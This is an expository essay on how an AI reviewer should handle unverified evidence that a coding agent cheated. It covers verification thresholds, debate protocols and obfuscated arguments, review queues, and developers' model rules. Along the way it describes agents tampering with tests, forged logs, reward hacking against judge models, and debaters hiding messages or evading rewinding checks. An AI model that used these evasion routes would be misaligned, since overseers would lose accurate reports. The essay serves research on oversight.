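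A check that gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether the log is genuine or forged, is worth about 7.1 hours by the same method. But a check is worth nothing if all its possible results lead to the same action. With these figures, suspending the merge rights is the best choice whenever the chance that the log is genuine is between about 13% and 63%. An engineer's glance at the format might raise that chance from 40% to 60%, or lower it to 20%, but the reviewer would suspend the rights either way, so they shouldn't spend time on that check.

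These sums hold only if the rollback will be as useful after the check as before it. It may become less useful if colleagues keep building on the agent's code in the meantime. Suspending the merge rights while the engineer looks for the original slows the spread of any bad code and keeps the rollback available.

### When to pay for the costly check

An overseer with thousands of items can't work through these sums by hand. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) studies how software could decide. It calls a fast, unreliable check weak verification and a resource-intensive, trusted one strong verification. For the excerpt, the weak check would be a model that scores how genuine the text looks, and the strong check would be fetching the signed original.

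The weak check gives each item a score between 0 and 1. The software then accepts the item, rejects it, or runs the strong check and follows its result. Kiyani and colleagues first assume that the scores are calibrated, meaning that 70% of the items that score 0.7 are good. The best policy then rejects items below a lower threshold, accepts items above an upper one, and sends everything in between to the strong check. If a mistake in either direction is ten times as bad as running the strong check, the thresholds are 0.1 and 0.9.

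The reviewer's figures produce the same pattern. If finding the original takes five hours, it's worth doing when the chance that the log is genuine is between about 15% and 89%.

A weak check has to be both calibrated and sharp to be useful. A sharp check often gives scores near 0 or 1. If 92% of a company's logs are genuine, a program that gives every log a score of 0.92 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help anyone work out which logs are genuine.

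Real scores may not be calibrated, so Kiyani and colleagues also designed an algorithm that adjusts the two thresholds as it runs. The user limits the share of bad items it may accept and the share of good items it may reject. The algorithm also sends a small random sample of the confident cases to the strong check. Without these spot checks, it could start accepting nearly everything and get no evidence of its errors. If it spot-checks one confident case in twenty, it counts each result twenty times to stand in for the cases it didn't check. The researchers proved that the error rates stay near the chosen limits over a long run, even if the weak check is poor or the items change over time.

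They tested the algorithm on Sudoku puzzles, which a model filled in one digit at a time, and on mathematics problems.

| Sudoku policy | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Strong check every time | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| Adaptive, 1% error limits | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Adaptive, 10% error limits | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Weak check only | 33.6% | 0 |

With 1% limits, the algorithm used 46% fewer strong checks and solved almost as many puzzles. The saving was smaller on the hardest mathematics problems, where the weak scores were less decisive. On those problems, it reached 60% accuracy with 2 strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% accuracy with 2.8 when it checked everything.

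Unlike Sudoku digits, log excerpts may have been forged to deceive the overseer. The guarantee covers the average over all items, so an attacker could use crude forgeries to hide skillful ones. If the limit on accepting bad items is 5%, the software could catch 95 crude forgeries, accept 5 skillful ones and still be within the limit. Kiyani and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm uses only the weak score and ignores each item's context. It would be sensible for an overseer to set separate limits for different kinds of evidence, and to send anything that could trigger a lasting action to the strong check whatever its score.

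### Looking for reasons not to act

A reviewer that decides to check something must also decide what to look for. Most systems that verify an agent's action before it happens look for evidence that the action is right. Oh, Heo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* that a wrong action can pass every check of this kind. Suppose a user asks an agent to split last night's dinner bill among the people who attended. The agent confirms the amount and the guest list on the invitation, and both are correct, but one guest had canceled by message.

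Their procedure, BlackSwan, looks for evidence against the action instead. Whenever an agent proposes a change, the software holds the action and takes the agent's model through three steps. The model first writes down what the action should accomplish. It then lists specific ways the action could be wrong and ties each to a particular part of the proposed code. Finally, it tests every suspicion, using information it already has or new steps that only read data. It must mark each suspicion true, false or "deferred", which means that the evidence could neither confirm nor dismiss it. A single confirmed suspicion stops the action, and the agent drafts another.

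The model has to finish its list of suspicions before it looks at any new evidence. If it could add more as it went, it would tend to add the ones it expected to resolve easily.

Oh and colleagues tested BlackSwan mainly on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents run errands across nine simulated apps. On the 417 harder tasks, an agent using the model Qwen3.5-27B completed 58.4% with no verification and 84.7% with BlackSwan. The best rival result was 69.8%, from ACCORD, a method that looks for support for each action. A further test, with the model's extended reasoning switched off, separated the two main ideas:

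| | List fixed before testing | No fixed list |
|---|---|---|
| Looks for evidence against the action | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| Looks for evidence in favor | 76.0% | 72.6% |

Looking for evidence against the action made almost no difference unless the model also had to commit to a list. This suggests that adding "consider how you might be wrong" to a reviewer's instructions does very little by itself.

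BlackSwan rejected 54.4% of the actions it examined, compared with 8.4% for ACCORD. Many of the rejected actions must have been harmless, but BlackSwan objected to the action that ends a task more often when the task had failed (20.7%) than when it had succeeded (2.9%). ACCORD did the reverse, objecting in 1.8% of failed tasks and 4.1% of successful ones. On three of the four models, BlackSwan completed 1.4 to 2.3 times as many tasks as an unverified agent, but cost 1.5 to 9.4 times as much.

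The "deferred" verdict is the part of BlackSwan that an overseer should change. A deferred suspicion doesn't stop the action. Oh and colleagues have in mind doubts that only the action can resolve, such as whether the network will fail during the call, so waiting would be pointless. But suppose the reviewer proposes to revoke the coding agent's access permanently and lists the suspicion that someone forged the log. Until the server's original log is found, the reviewer's honest verdict is "deferred", and under BlackSwan's rule the agent would lose its access.

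The reviewer's rule should depend on the action. While a suspicion is deferred, the reviewer can let a one-day suspension go ahead if the chance of misconduct is above 17%, but should block a permanent revocation and send the open question to someone who can answer it. For ambiguous instructions, Oh and colleagues suggest a similar approach. The same suspicion can recur each time the agent drafts a new action, and they propose treating that repetition as a signal to ask the user.

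### What developers tell their models

An AI reviewer also comes with rules from its developer. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version of those rules on October 29, 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the previous version and found the ranking of instructions essentially unchanged, so text in a tool result or a quoted document still has no authority of its own. Anthropic's constitution applies the same idea to approvals. If another AI agent passes on an approval it lacks the authority to give, Claude should treat it as a report that someone gave approval. The report might be true, but Claude should check it before doing anything drastic.

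OpenAI has also written more about what its models should do with information that isn't an instruction. According to its *Model Release Notes*, it updated the Model Spec in August 2026 to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The October version adds a section on using memories, earlier conversations and context from tools. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) calls this section the most interesting part for companies that build agents. Mowshowitz summarizes the section as advising models to use context to adjust a response, but not to generalize too far from it or let it override the details of the request.

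An agent may see signs that it is in a simulation or a test, where nothing it does has real consequences, but be unable to verify this. Under a new rule in the October version, it should treat the side effects of its actions as real anyway, unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise. The threshold argument applies here too, because carelessness in the real world can do far more harm than unnecessary caution in a simulation. Mowshowitz thinks it odd that the rule mentions only side effects, since the main effects are presumably real as well.

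Other rules are less helpful to a reviewer. The 2025 version of OpenAI's rules told models to default to inaction when two of the highest-ranking principles conflict. That makes sense for an assistant about to send an email, which it can't take back. But if a model is supposed to stop a misbehaving agent and does nothing, the agent keeps its merge rights. The October version also lets users explicitly override the principle that a model should control and communicate side effects. Mowshowitz regrets this change, though he reports Claude Opus's opinion that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do.

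Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's models should now flag any evidence of misalignment or compromised oversight. That standard is so low that an unsigned excerpt about deleted tests would meet it. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution asks Claude to tell the people it works for about rogue behavior by other AI systems, even if they haven't asked. But it also tells Claude, at least for now, to rule out reporting misconduct to outsiders without authorization, because Claude's judgment isn't good enough yet and mistakes could do a lot of damage.

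Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as a set of rules for action and Anthropic's as more concerned with character, but on this point both fit the rule about reversible steps. A colleague can investigate and close an internal report quickly, whereas an accusation sent to a regulator or a newspaper is hard to take back. The reviewer should therefore report the excerpt to its own overseers immediately, give the 40% estimate, and say that nobody has checked it.

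Both documents describe how the models should behave. As Cornelißen points out, OpenAI writes that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### The queue

Suppose an internal alarm takes someone 15 minutes to dismiss if nothing is wrong and saves five hours if something is. The threshold for raising it is then a probability of just under 5% that something is wrong. But the reviewer estimated that probability at 5% for any agent before a log arrived, so a model that followed this rule would raise an alarm about every run. Each alarm would be worthwhile if someone had 15 minutes to check it, but this many alarms would soon take up all the time people had for checking them.

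Suppose 200 suspended items arrive each day and the company's staff can review 150. The backlog grows by 50 a day, reaching 1,000 items after 20 days. If the staff review items in order, one that arrives on day 20 will wait almost a week. The wait reaches three days on the ninth day, and after that, suspensions like the one in the example will last long enough to do more harm than good.

Reordering the queue doesn't shrink it, so the company has to review more items or send fewer to its staff. A two-threshold policy is one way to send fewer. If the Sudoku result carried over, about 108 of the 200 items would need a person, which the staff could manage easily. If the saving were closer to the one on the hardest mathematics problems, about 143 would, and a busy Monday could start the backlog again. These figures aren't forecasts, but the gap between them shows how much the staff's workload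 depends on how well the weak check separates good items from bad ones.

It also helps to group items that raise the same question. The two excerpts from the same sender both depend on whether that sender's material is genuine, and one check of the logging server settles both. A queue of questions will usually be shorter than a queue of items. It is also harder to flood, because someone who sends 500 fake logs to bury a real one adds only one entry if the software can tell that the fake logs share a source.

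It is better to rank checks by their value divided by the time they take than by the seriousness of the accusation, because the sender chooses how serious the accusation is. If finding the original of the excerpt takes one hour and is worth 11.3 hours, it should come before a check that takes four hours and is worth 20. Items whose decisions are due soon should move up, since a check loses most of its value once the code has been merged.

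Any default for items that nobody reviews by their deadline helps whoever benefits from delay. This includes having the software withdraw them, as with a conditional admission whose proof never arrives. If an unreviewed suspension continues, anyone can lock an agent out for weeks by sending unsigned text. If it lapses, a dishonest agent only has to keep the reviewer waiting, as does a developer who controls the logging server and doesn't want to look for the original.

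The default can depend on who could have supplied the missing evidence. If the anonymous sender never answers a request for the full log, the excerpt should stop counting against the agent, and the agent should get its merge rights back. If the agent's own developer has the full log and won't produce it, the suspension should continue and a more senior person should take over the case. Courts do something similar when they let a jury draw an unfavorable conclusion about a party that destroyed or withheld evidence.

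Expiry should not count as approval of the code in either case. An item can leave the queue because time ran out, but the merge still needs its own justification, such as a fresh run of the original tests. Marking the item "expired without review" also keeps anyone from later reading the lapse as a finding that the agent was innocent.

Hiring more reviewers, or asking the existing ones to go faster, is limited by approval fatigue. People who have to approve a long series of mostly harmless requests stop reading them. The best-known evidence comes from medicine, where *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of the safety alerts from their prescribing software. Many of those overrides were probably correct, since a lot of the alerts were irrelevant to the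 patient. But dismissing irrelevant alerts becomes a habit, which makes doctors more likely to miss the ones that matter.

BlackSwan's 54.4% rejection rate becomes a problem if people have to handle the rejections. When an agent redrafts its own rejected action, each rejection takes some extra computing time. If each one went to a person, more than half of all proposed changes would interrupt somebody, and that person would soon start approving changes without checking them properly.

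Standing permissions reduce the number of requests for human approval. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes letting users of dots, the company's always-on agents, define in advance what an agent may do on its own, with a separate check before it acts. A reviewer could have similar permission to copy repositories, rerun tests and suspend merge rights for up to three days, and would need a person only for rollbacks and revocations. Most of the few requests that still reached people would deserve some thought.

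The company can also test whether its staff are still reading the logs they review. Airport security systems do this by occasionally showing screeners an image of a weapon that isn't in the bag. The company could occasionally add a log it knows is forged to the review queue and count how many people approve it. If most reviewers approve it, review is no longer a strong check on the doubtful cases that any policy sends there.

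## Settling disputed claims through debate

Even with a well-run queue, a reviewer can make only a few checks on each case and may not know which of them would settle it. Debate is a way to find out, because the two AI systems narrow their disagreement to a point small enough to check, and the judge checks only that point.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) illustrates debate with a choice of vacation. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who ruled after Bob's opening would have forgotten about the passport, and one who ruled after Alice's reply wouldn't have known about the expedited service. The judge therefore waits until one debater can add nothing that could change the result.

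### One end point out of 64

Suppose Alice claims that the coding agent did its work honestly. She splits this into four claims that together would establish it: the agent changed only the files it was supposed to change, it ran the tests it was given, those tests passed, and its report was accurate. She can split each of these into four narrower claims, and each of those into four more. The third level then has 64 claims, such as "the billing tests did not change between 13:10 and 13:20", and the judge could check any of them against a single record.

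If the main claim is false and the splits are sound, at least one of the four claims below it is false. Bob, who argues that the agent cheated, picks a false one. Alice defends it with four smaller claims, and Bob picks again. After three choices they reach one of 64 end points, and the judge checks only that one.

One check can be enough because Bob wants to win. He loses if all 64 end points are true, so if one is false, he will try to lead the judge to it. The result is therefore evidence about the whole tree, but only to the extent that Bob chooses well. Suppose exactly one end point is false. If Bob always picks the right branch, the judge is certain to find the flaw. If he is right 90% of the time at each level, the chance is 73%, and if he is right half the time, it is 12.5%. If he guesses, it is 1 in 64, the same as if the judge had picked an end point at random.

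Bob can also object that the four claims wouldn't establish the claim above them even if they were all true, and the judge then examines that step. Barnes and Christiano added this option in *Debate update* because dishonest debaters had been building misleading arguments from true claims.

### The 2018 game

In the game Irving and colleagues proposed, both debaters see a question and state an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge picks whoever gave the most true, useful information. The game is zero-sum, but the debaters may give the same answer, so the rules don't force either one to lie. The approach depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues regard whether that is true as a question for experiments.

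"AI Safety via Debate" proves a theorem in which the human judge is replaced by a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. This program can solve problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check, if it judges answers directly. If it judges a debate between perfect players, it can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

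For example, Alice might state how many prime numbers there are below a large number, and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, she is wrong about at least one half. Bob says which half is wrong, Alice splits that half in two, and they continue until they disagree about whether a single number is prime. For a range of a million numbers, this takes about 20 rounds.

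The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never gets the last step wrong. Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole image, while the judge, a small neural network, saw only the four or six pixels they revealed. The judge identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels, and debate raised this to 88.9%. With four pixels, debate raised accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%. In these debates, the lying debater had to name a false digit at the start. When it did not have to, accuracy was only 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

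### Cross-examination

Making debaters commit is harder in ordinary language. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues had people debate tricky physics problems and found that dishonest debaters often used ambiguous terms to avoid being refuted. In one debate about a melting iceberg with air trapped inside, a debater said the iceberg's "displacement" increases, which could refer to the ice alone or to the ice and air together. The claim was true under one meaning and supported the wrong answer under the other, so the debater switched between them depending on what the opponent attacked.

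Alice could do the same by saying the tests were "intact". If "intact" means the test file was unchanged at the end, the claim would be true even of Ghosh's runs in which Sonnet restored the file after cheating, so it wouldn't show honesty. If it means nobody ever altered the file, it would show honesty but would be false of those runs.

Cross-examination keeps the same players but lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, before any message revealed which claim would be attacked. This is easy with a language model, because the software can rerun it without the later messages. Bob asks a copy of Alice what "intact" means and attacks whichever claim her answer makes false. If several copies give different answers, he shows the judge the contradiction. The debater who wins the last disputed claim wins the debate.

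Barnes and colleagues proved that cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long. The proof again assumes unlimited computing power, and also that each debater can predict how the other would answer. The researchers tell the judge to assume that one debater is perfectly honest, so the judge can accept anything the two agree on. This is reasonable in training, where the aim is to make honesty the best strategy, but riskier in a real review, where two copies of one model could agree on the same mistake.

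### Doubly-efficient debate

An honest debater with limited computing power might need centuries to refute a claim that a liar made in a second. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only slightly more computation than the task itself requires, even against a liar with unlimited computing power.

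In the simplest version of debate, Alice writes out every step of her work, Bob names one step that he thinks is wrong, and a human judge checks that step. Alice wins if the step is correct or if Bob can't name one. The number of human judgments this takes provably stays the same however long the work is.

People don't always agree, so in another version Alice gives a probability for each human judgment. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a review of research on caffeine and learning. Alice leaves out a study and says there is a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob challenges this, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%. The honest side wins at least 60% of such debates, and repeating the debate raises that figure.

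This version assumes that the final answer isn't too sensitive to individual judgments. If no judgment's probability changes by more than one percentage point, the final answer's probability must change by at most K points. The number of human judgments needed grows with K². It doesn't depend on the length of the work, but it can still be huge. With K equal to 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million samples of the disputed judgment, though constants in proofs like this are usually much larger than a working system needs.

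Alice also has to write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the written argument can be far too long to produce even when the AI's own reasoning is short. When that happens, the debaters have to go back to splitting claims and following one path down the tree.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Bob could lead the judge to the false end point because he knew where it was. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument that both debaters know is flawed, even though neither can find the flaw. They call this an obfuscated argument.

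Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but no publicly known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater claims that it has no factors below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims must be false, but Bob would have to factor RSA-2048 to know which, and splitting the ranges further doesn't help him.

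They also give a recipe that Alice can use to defend any false claim F. She picks a statement A that is equally likely to be true or false and that neither debater can settle, then argues for "A" and "if A, then F". Because F is false, exactly one of these is false. She splits both in the same way, using new statements, which gives four claims, exactly one of them false. Three rounds of this four-way split produce 64 final claims, only one of them false. As far as Bob can tell, each is 98% likely to be true, so the judge will usually check a true one and rule for Alice.

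The judge can't solve this by distrusting long arguments, because an honest one can look the same as an obfuscated one. In both cases the opponent insists there must be a mistake somewhere, and every step the judge checks seems fine. Barnes and Christiano could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they studied. They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough to hold up despite a few flaws.

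### Prover-estimator debate

In a protocol from 2025, Alice, the prover, splits claims into parts. Bob, the estimator, only has to estimate how likely each part is to be true, rather than find the flaw, and Alice has to show that his estimates are wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the current version, which corrects an error in the original main theorem.

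Alice starts by answering the main question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. In each round, Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into parts. Bob gives probabilities for the parts, including how they depend on each other. The software makes a random draw from these probabilities to see whether they support the current claim, and Alice chooses one part for the next round. In the last round, a human judgment replaces the draw. Alice's payoff for each round, which Bob loses, is

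w × s × (outcome − p)

where p is Bob's earlier probability for the claim and the outcome is 1 if the draw or the human supports it and 0 otherwise. The sign s is +1 if Alice called p too low, −1 if she called it too high, and 0 if she called it about right. The weight w grows from round to round.

Suppose Alice offers the obfuscated argument with 64 end points. Bob says that exactly one of the first four claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so each gets 75%. That agrees with his view that the main claim is false. On the next level each part gets 15/16, and each end point gets 63/64. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either. If she calls 63/64 too low, she gains 1/64 when the end point is true and loses 63/64 when it is false. On average she gets

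63/64 × 1/64 − 1/64 × 63/64 = 0

She also gets a reward at the start if a draw from Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer, but here Bob estimates that her answer is wrong. She therefore gets no reward for the obfuscated argument, even though Bob never found the flaw.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob with somewhat more computing power who can hold her average payoff to a limit that depends on how often her answers are right. An honest Alice who knows the answers to all the parts can earn the full amount if her splits meet the condition described below. If training reaches the equilibrium in which Bob responds as well as possible to Alice, she will answer nearly all questions correctly. This result is an average over many questions, so it doesn't guarantee the right answer in any particular debate. The limit on Bob's extra work also grows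 very quickly with the number of parts in each split, and one factor in it rises from about 16,000 for four parts to more than 10 billion for ten.

### Stability

The condition is called stability. A split of a claim into parts is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the claim has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong. If a claim needs all four of its parts, ρ is 4, so a 1% chance of being wrong in each part could mean a 4% chance that the claim is wrong. If it needs all 100 of its parts, ρ is 100, and a 1% chance in each part could mean the claim is certain to be wrong.

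Claims that rest on a lot of overlapping evidence are more stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. A quarter of those favorable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

Without stability, a dishonest Bob can defeat a true argument. He lowers his probability for each of 100 true parts by one percentage point, and the combined errors let him call the main claim false. Alice can challenge only one part at a time, so she gains almost nothing by exposing the error in it. The protection against false arguments doesn't depend on stability, so the protocol errs by rejecting some true ones. An overseer should therefore treat Alice's defeat as a failure to prove the claim, and as only fairly weak evidence that the claim is false.

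Stability also affects how much training the debaters need. The number of debates needed before they get a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ raised to the number of levels. With ρ equal to 4 and three levels, that is about 64, which is no better than searching the 64 end points at random. Alice's claim that the agent was honest has this problem because all of its parts must hold. A claim supported independently by the repository, a backup and a server record would need fewer debates.

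In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play the full game on reasoning tasks with long texts and checkable answers. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory but still found misaligned incentives, so developers can't yet assume the theorem will hold for real models.

### Honest debaters with other aims

These theorems are about whether the judge reaches the right verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can win with accurate claims and still use the debate for another purpose. For instance, in a debate about whether the log excerpt is genuine, Bob might keep choosing true points that also mention the agent's past failures. The reviewer could rule correctly on the excerpt but start its next review with a lower opinion of the agent.

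Holland and colleagues study this mathematically, using the version of doubly-efficient debate in which Alice states probabilities. The judge has to allow a small difference between her figure and the raters' answers (1/600 when K is 1). Alice can shift her figures within that margin, without affecting her chance of winning, to send information about a question the judge never asked. Each shift reveals very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

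They suggest having the opponent check for shifts that persist over several rounds. This leaves Alice less room to pass information, but it gives the judge more work and addresses only this one method. A reviewer could also keep the transcript out of later reviews and pass on only the verdict and the fact that decided it.

### Rewinding a single AI system

Debate also needs at least one debater who will argue for the truth. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) remove this requirement by using a single AI system, the prover, whose state the judge can save and restore. The prover works out its answers to all the smaller questions its conclusion depends on. The judge asks for one answer, restores the prover to its earlier state, and asks for another. Because the prover doesn't remember the previous question, it can't adjust its next answer to fit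 the one it already gave.

The method works for conclusions that stay the same unless more than a certain fraction of the smaller answers change. A prover with a wrong conclusion must then have gotten more than that fraction of the smaller answers wrong. If the fraction is 5%, 60 random checks will miss every wrong answer less than 5% of the time. The number of checks needed depends on the fraction, not on the size of the computation.

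Guan and colleagues tested this on computations that repeatedly called a program for recognizing handwritten digits. The largest called it about 67 million times. The judge typically needed about 76 calls to verify the result, with less than a one in a trillion chance of being fooled. After some one-time preparation, verification was faster than repeating the whole computation only when the computation made more than about seven million calls. For the largest computation, verification took an eighth of the time.

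The guarantee fails if the prover can keep notes somewhere the judge doesn't restore, which a coding agent with access to files or the internet could easily do. It also doesn't apply to a finding of misconduct that depends entirely on one log, because changing the answer to a single question, whether the log is genuine, would reverse the finding.

### Results with human judges

*Empirical Progress on Debate* discusses the early experiments, which gave debaters a story that the judge couldn't read. The debaters could quote from it, and software confirmed which quotations were real. In the best known of these studies, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues found that human judges answered 88% of questions correctly after a debate, compared with 60% without help, and model judges answered 76% correctly, compared with 48%.

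Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), studies from 2023 and 2024 found that judges did worse with consultancy. With human consultants, this was often because the consultant hid the relevant evidence. But consultancy is easy to beat. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites evidence that judges agree more often with stronger consultants, which makes them less accurate. As consultants get stronger, debate could therefore look better by comparison without improving. A fairer comparison gives the judge a separate argument for each side, with no exchange between them.

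More recent experiments recorded what people believed beforehand. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people judge factual claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used questions chosen so that the judges wouldn't already know the answers.

| Questions and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
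| COVID-19 claims, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 claims, consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| 2026 experiment, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| 2026 experiment, debate on related subtopics | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| 2026 experiment, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The COVID-19 result is the more convincing of the two because both groups started at about the same level and finished 10 points apart. Consultancy reduced accuracy most, from 65.5% to 52.6%, when the consultant contradicted people whose beliefs were in line with mainstream science.

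The 16-point gain in the 2026 experiment is statistically significant, but it probably overstates the benefit. The debate group began 10 points below the consultancy group and ended only 9 points above it, and some of the rise from such a low start may have been luck. The researchers also say the benefit carried over to related subtopics, but their own test gives no statistical support for that. As the paper's title says, weaker AI models didn't improve the way people did.

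### Results with model judges

Other work from 2026 is more favorable to model judges, with conditions. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested code, logic and mathematics problems and found that debate beat consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. One successful pairing had a small gap between the debater, Claude Opus 4.6, and the judge, Opus 4.5. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study of four kinds of oversight game. Debate had the highest success rate in that study, but every method did worse as the overseen system became stronger.

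Training the debaters can also help. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first study to show that such training makes judges more accurate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google DeepMind researchers trained a model on mathematics problems using only a judge model's scores as the reward. The scores kept rising, but the share of correct answers soon peaked and then fell, because the model had learned to write answers that the judge scored highly even when they were wrong. Training with debate reduced this problem.

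Models do much worse at judging open-ended research than at mathematics and code, where researchers can check the answers. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. With so few pairs, 60% is only just better than someone might score by lucky guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

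The models in *TASTE* judged alone, so a debate might have helped them. Still, a debate has to end in a question the judge can answer. A model judge can probably tell whether two timestamps match, but on this evidence it shouldn't make the final decision on whether a company's monitoring plan is good.

### Facts outside the debate

A verified quotation can settle a debate about a story, but the question about the unsigned log excerpt is what happened on a particular machine. Irving and colleagues say that debate works only if the evidence debaters reveal "cannot be a lie", and that debating how a coin landed is pointless if nobody ever shows the coin. Barnes and colleagues likewise left out questions that debaters could answer only by pointing to observations.

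The later theorems do allow for outside facts. In doubly-efficient debate, the last step can be settled by a human judgment, a search result, a sensor reading or the output of another program. The theorems assume that this result is correct. For the excerpt, the judge therefore needs a source that neither debater controls.

Suppose Bob says the excerpt is genuine and Alice says someone forged it. Alice points out that it mentions a test folder that didn't exist until the next day. Bob replies that the agent created the folder during the run and a colleague restored it the next day. The judge settles the point with one query for the folder in the repository's history. If Alice supplied a screenshot of the history instead, the judge would have another suspended item.

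The possibility of a check can keep debaters honest even if the judge never checks. Irving and colleagues informally tried a game in which two people describe a photograph to a judge who can't see it, and one of them has to lie about whether it shows a cat or a dog. Each can reveal one pixel. If Alice says that a pixel is green and Bob doesn't reveal it to prove her wrong, he has in effect admitted that she is right. The honest player usually won. A reviewer that can query the logging server only once could let the debaters use that query in the same way.

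If the original log no longer exists and no other record bears on the question, the debaters know no more than the judge. They can still point out inconsistencies in the excerpt, but if those don't settle the question, the judge would just be choosing the more persuasive debater.

### Should the judge be able to answer "undecided"?

A judge that has to name a winner in such a case will produce an unsupported finding. But if the judge can answer "undecided", and that verdict gives each debater half the value of a win, any debater who expects to lose more often than not has an incentive to confuse matters. An agent's defender could do this by repeating that logs can be forged. The option can also lead judges to put in less effort, and in an earlier example, a model that could defer its verdict on agents' steps was no more accurate on the steps it did judge.

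Irving and colleagues suggest that a debater who claims the answer can't be known should have to defend that claim. Alice could open by claiming that nobody can tell from the available records whether the excerpt is genuine. Bob wins if he can point to a record that settles it, and otherwise Alice wins. They describe a similar contest for a board game that may be too long to finish. Alice claims that 100 moves won't decide the game, and the two then play, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to hold out. If she survives 100 moves, she has proved her claim.

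This rule stops a debater from getting an "undecided" verdict just by making the debate confusing. The judge should still return that verdict when neither side has shown anything, as can happen with an obfuscated argument, but should then give neither debater any credit.

Debaters could also give probabilities, which are more informative than "undecided", as long as they are scored properly. Barnes and Christiano describe a claim that has a 98% chance of being true. An honest debater says 98%, and a dishonest one says 99.99%. If the debater who gave the truth a higher probability wins, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. A scoring rule that severely penalizes confident mistakes fixes this. Under the logarithmic rule, a debater's penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the true outcome. The penalty then averages 0.10 for the honest debater and 0.18 for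 the dishonest one.

An "undecided" verdict, like any report on a suspended item, should name the evidence that would settle the question. For the excerpt, that evidence is the original on the logging server.

The company also needs to know whether its judges answer "undecided" too often. Irving and colleagues warn that the company would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance all the time, but might miss cases where they should have and didn't. When an original log turns up later, the company can compare it with the earlier verdict. If the judge was confident and wrong, it should have answered "undecided".

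## Removing the influence of evidence that is rejected

If the original on the logging server shows that someone forged the excerpt, the reviewer should judge the agent as if the excerpt had never arrived. Judges ask jurors to do the same when they strike evidence the jury has already heard, and researchers have been testing since the 1950s whether jurors can do it.

### Jurors who have already heard it

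*The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) is a meta-analysis that pools 175 tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence moved verdicts toward the side it favored, and instructing jurors to ignore it did not fully remove the effect, which remained small but "quite robust".

Instructions to disregard evidence worked better when the judge said that the evidence was unreliable or irrelevant than when the judge gave no reason or said that it came from an illegal search. This makes sense because jurors know that a recording police made without a warrant may still be accurate. A forged log is an easier case because the reason for rejecting it is also a reason not to believe it.

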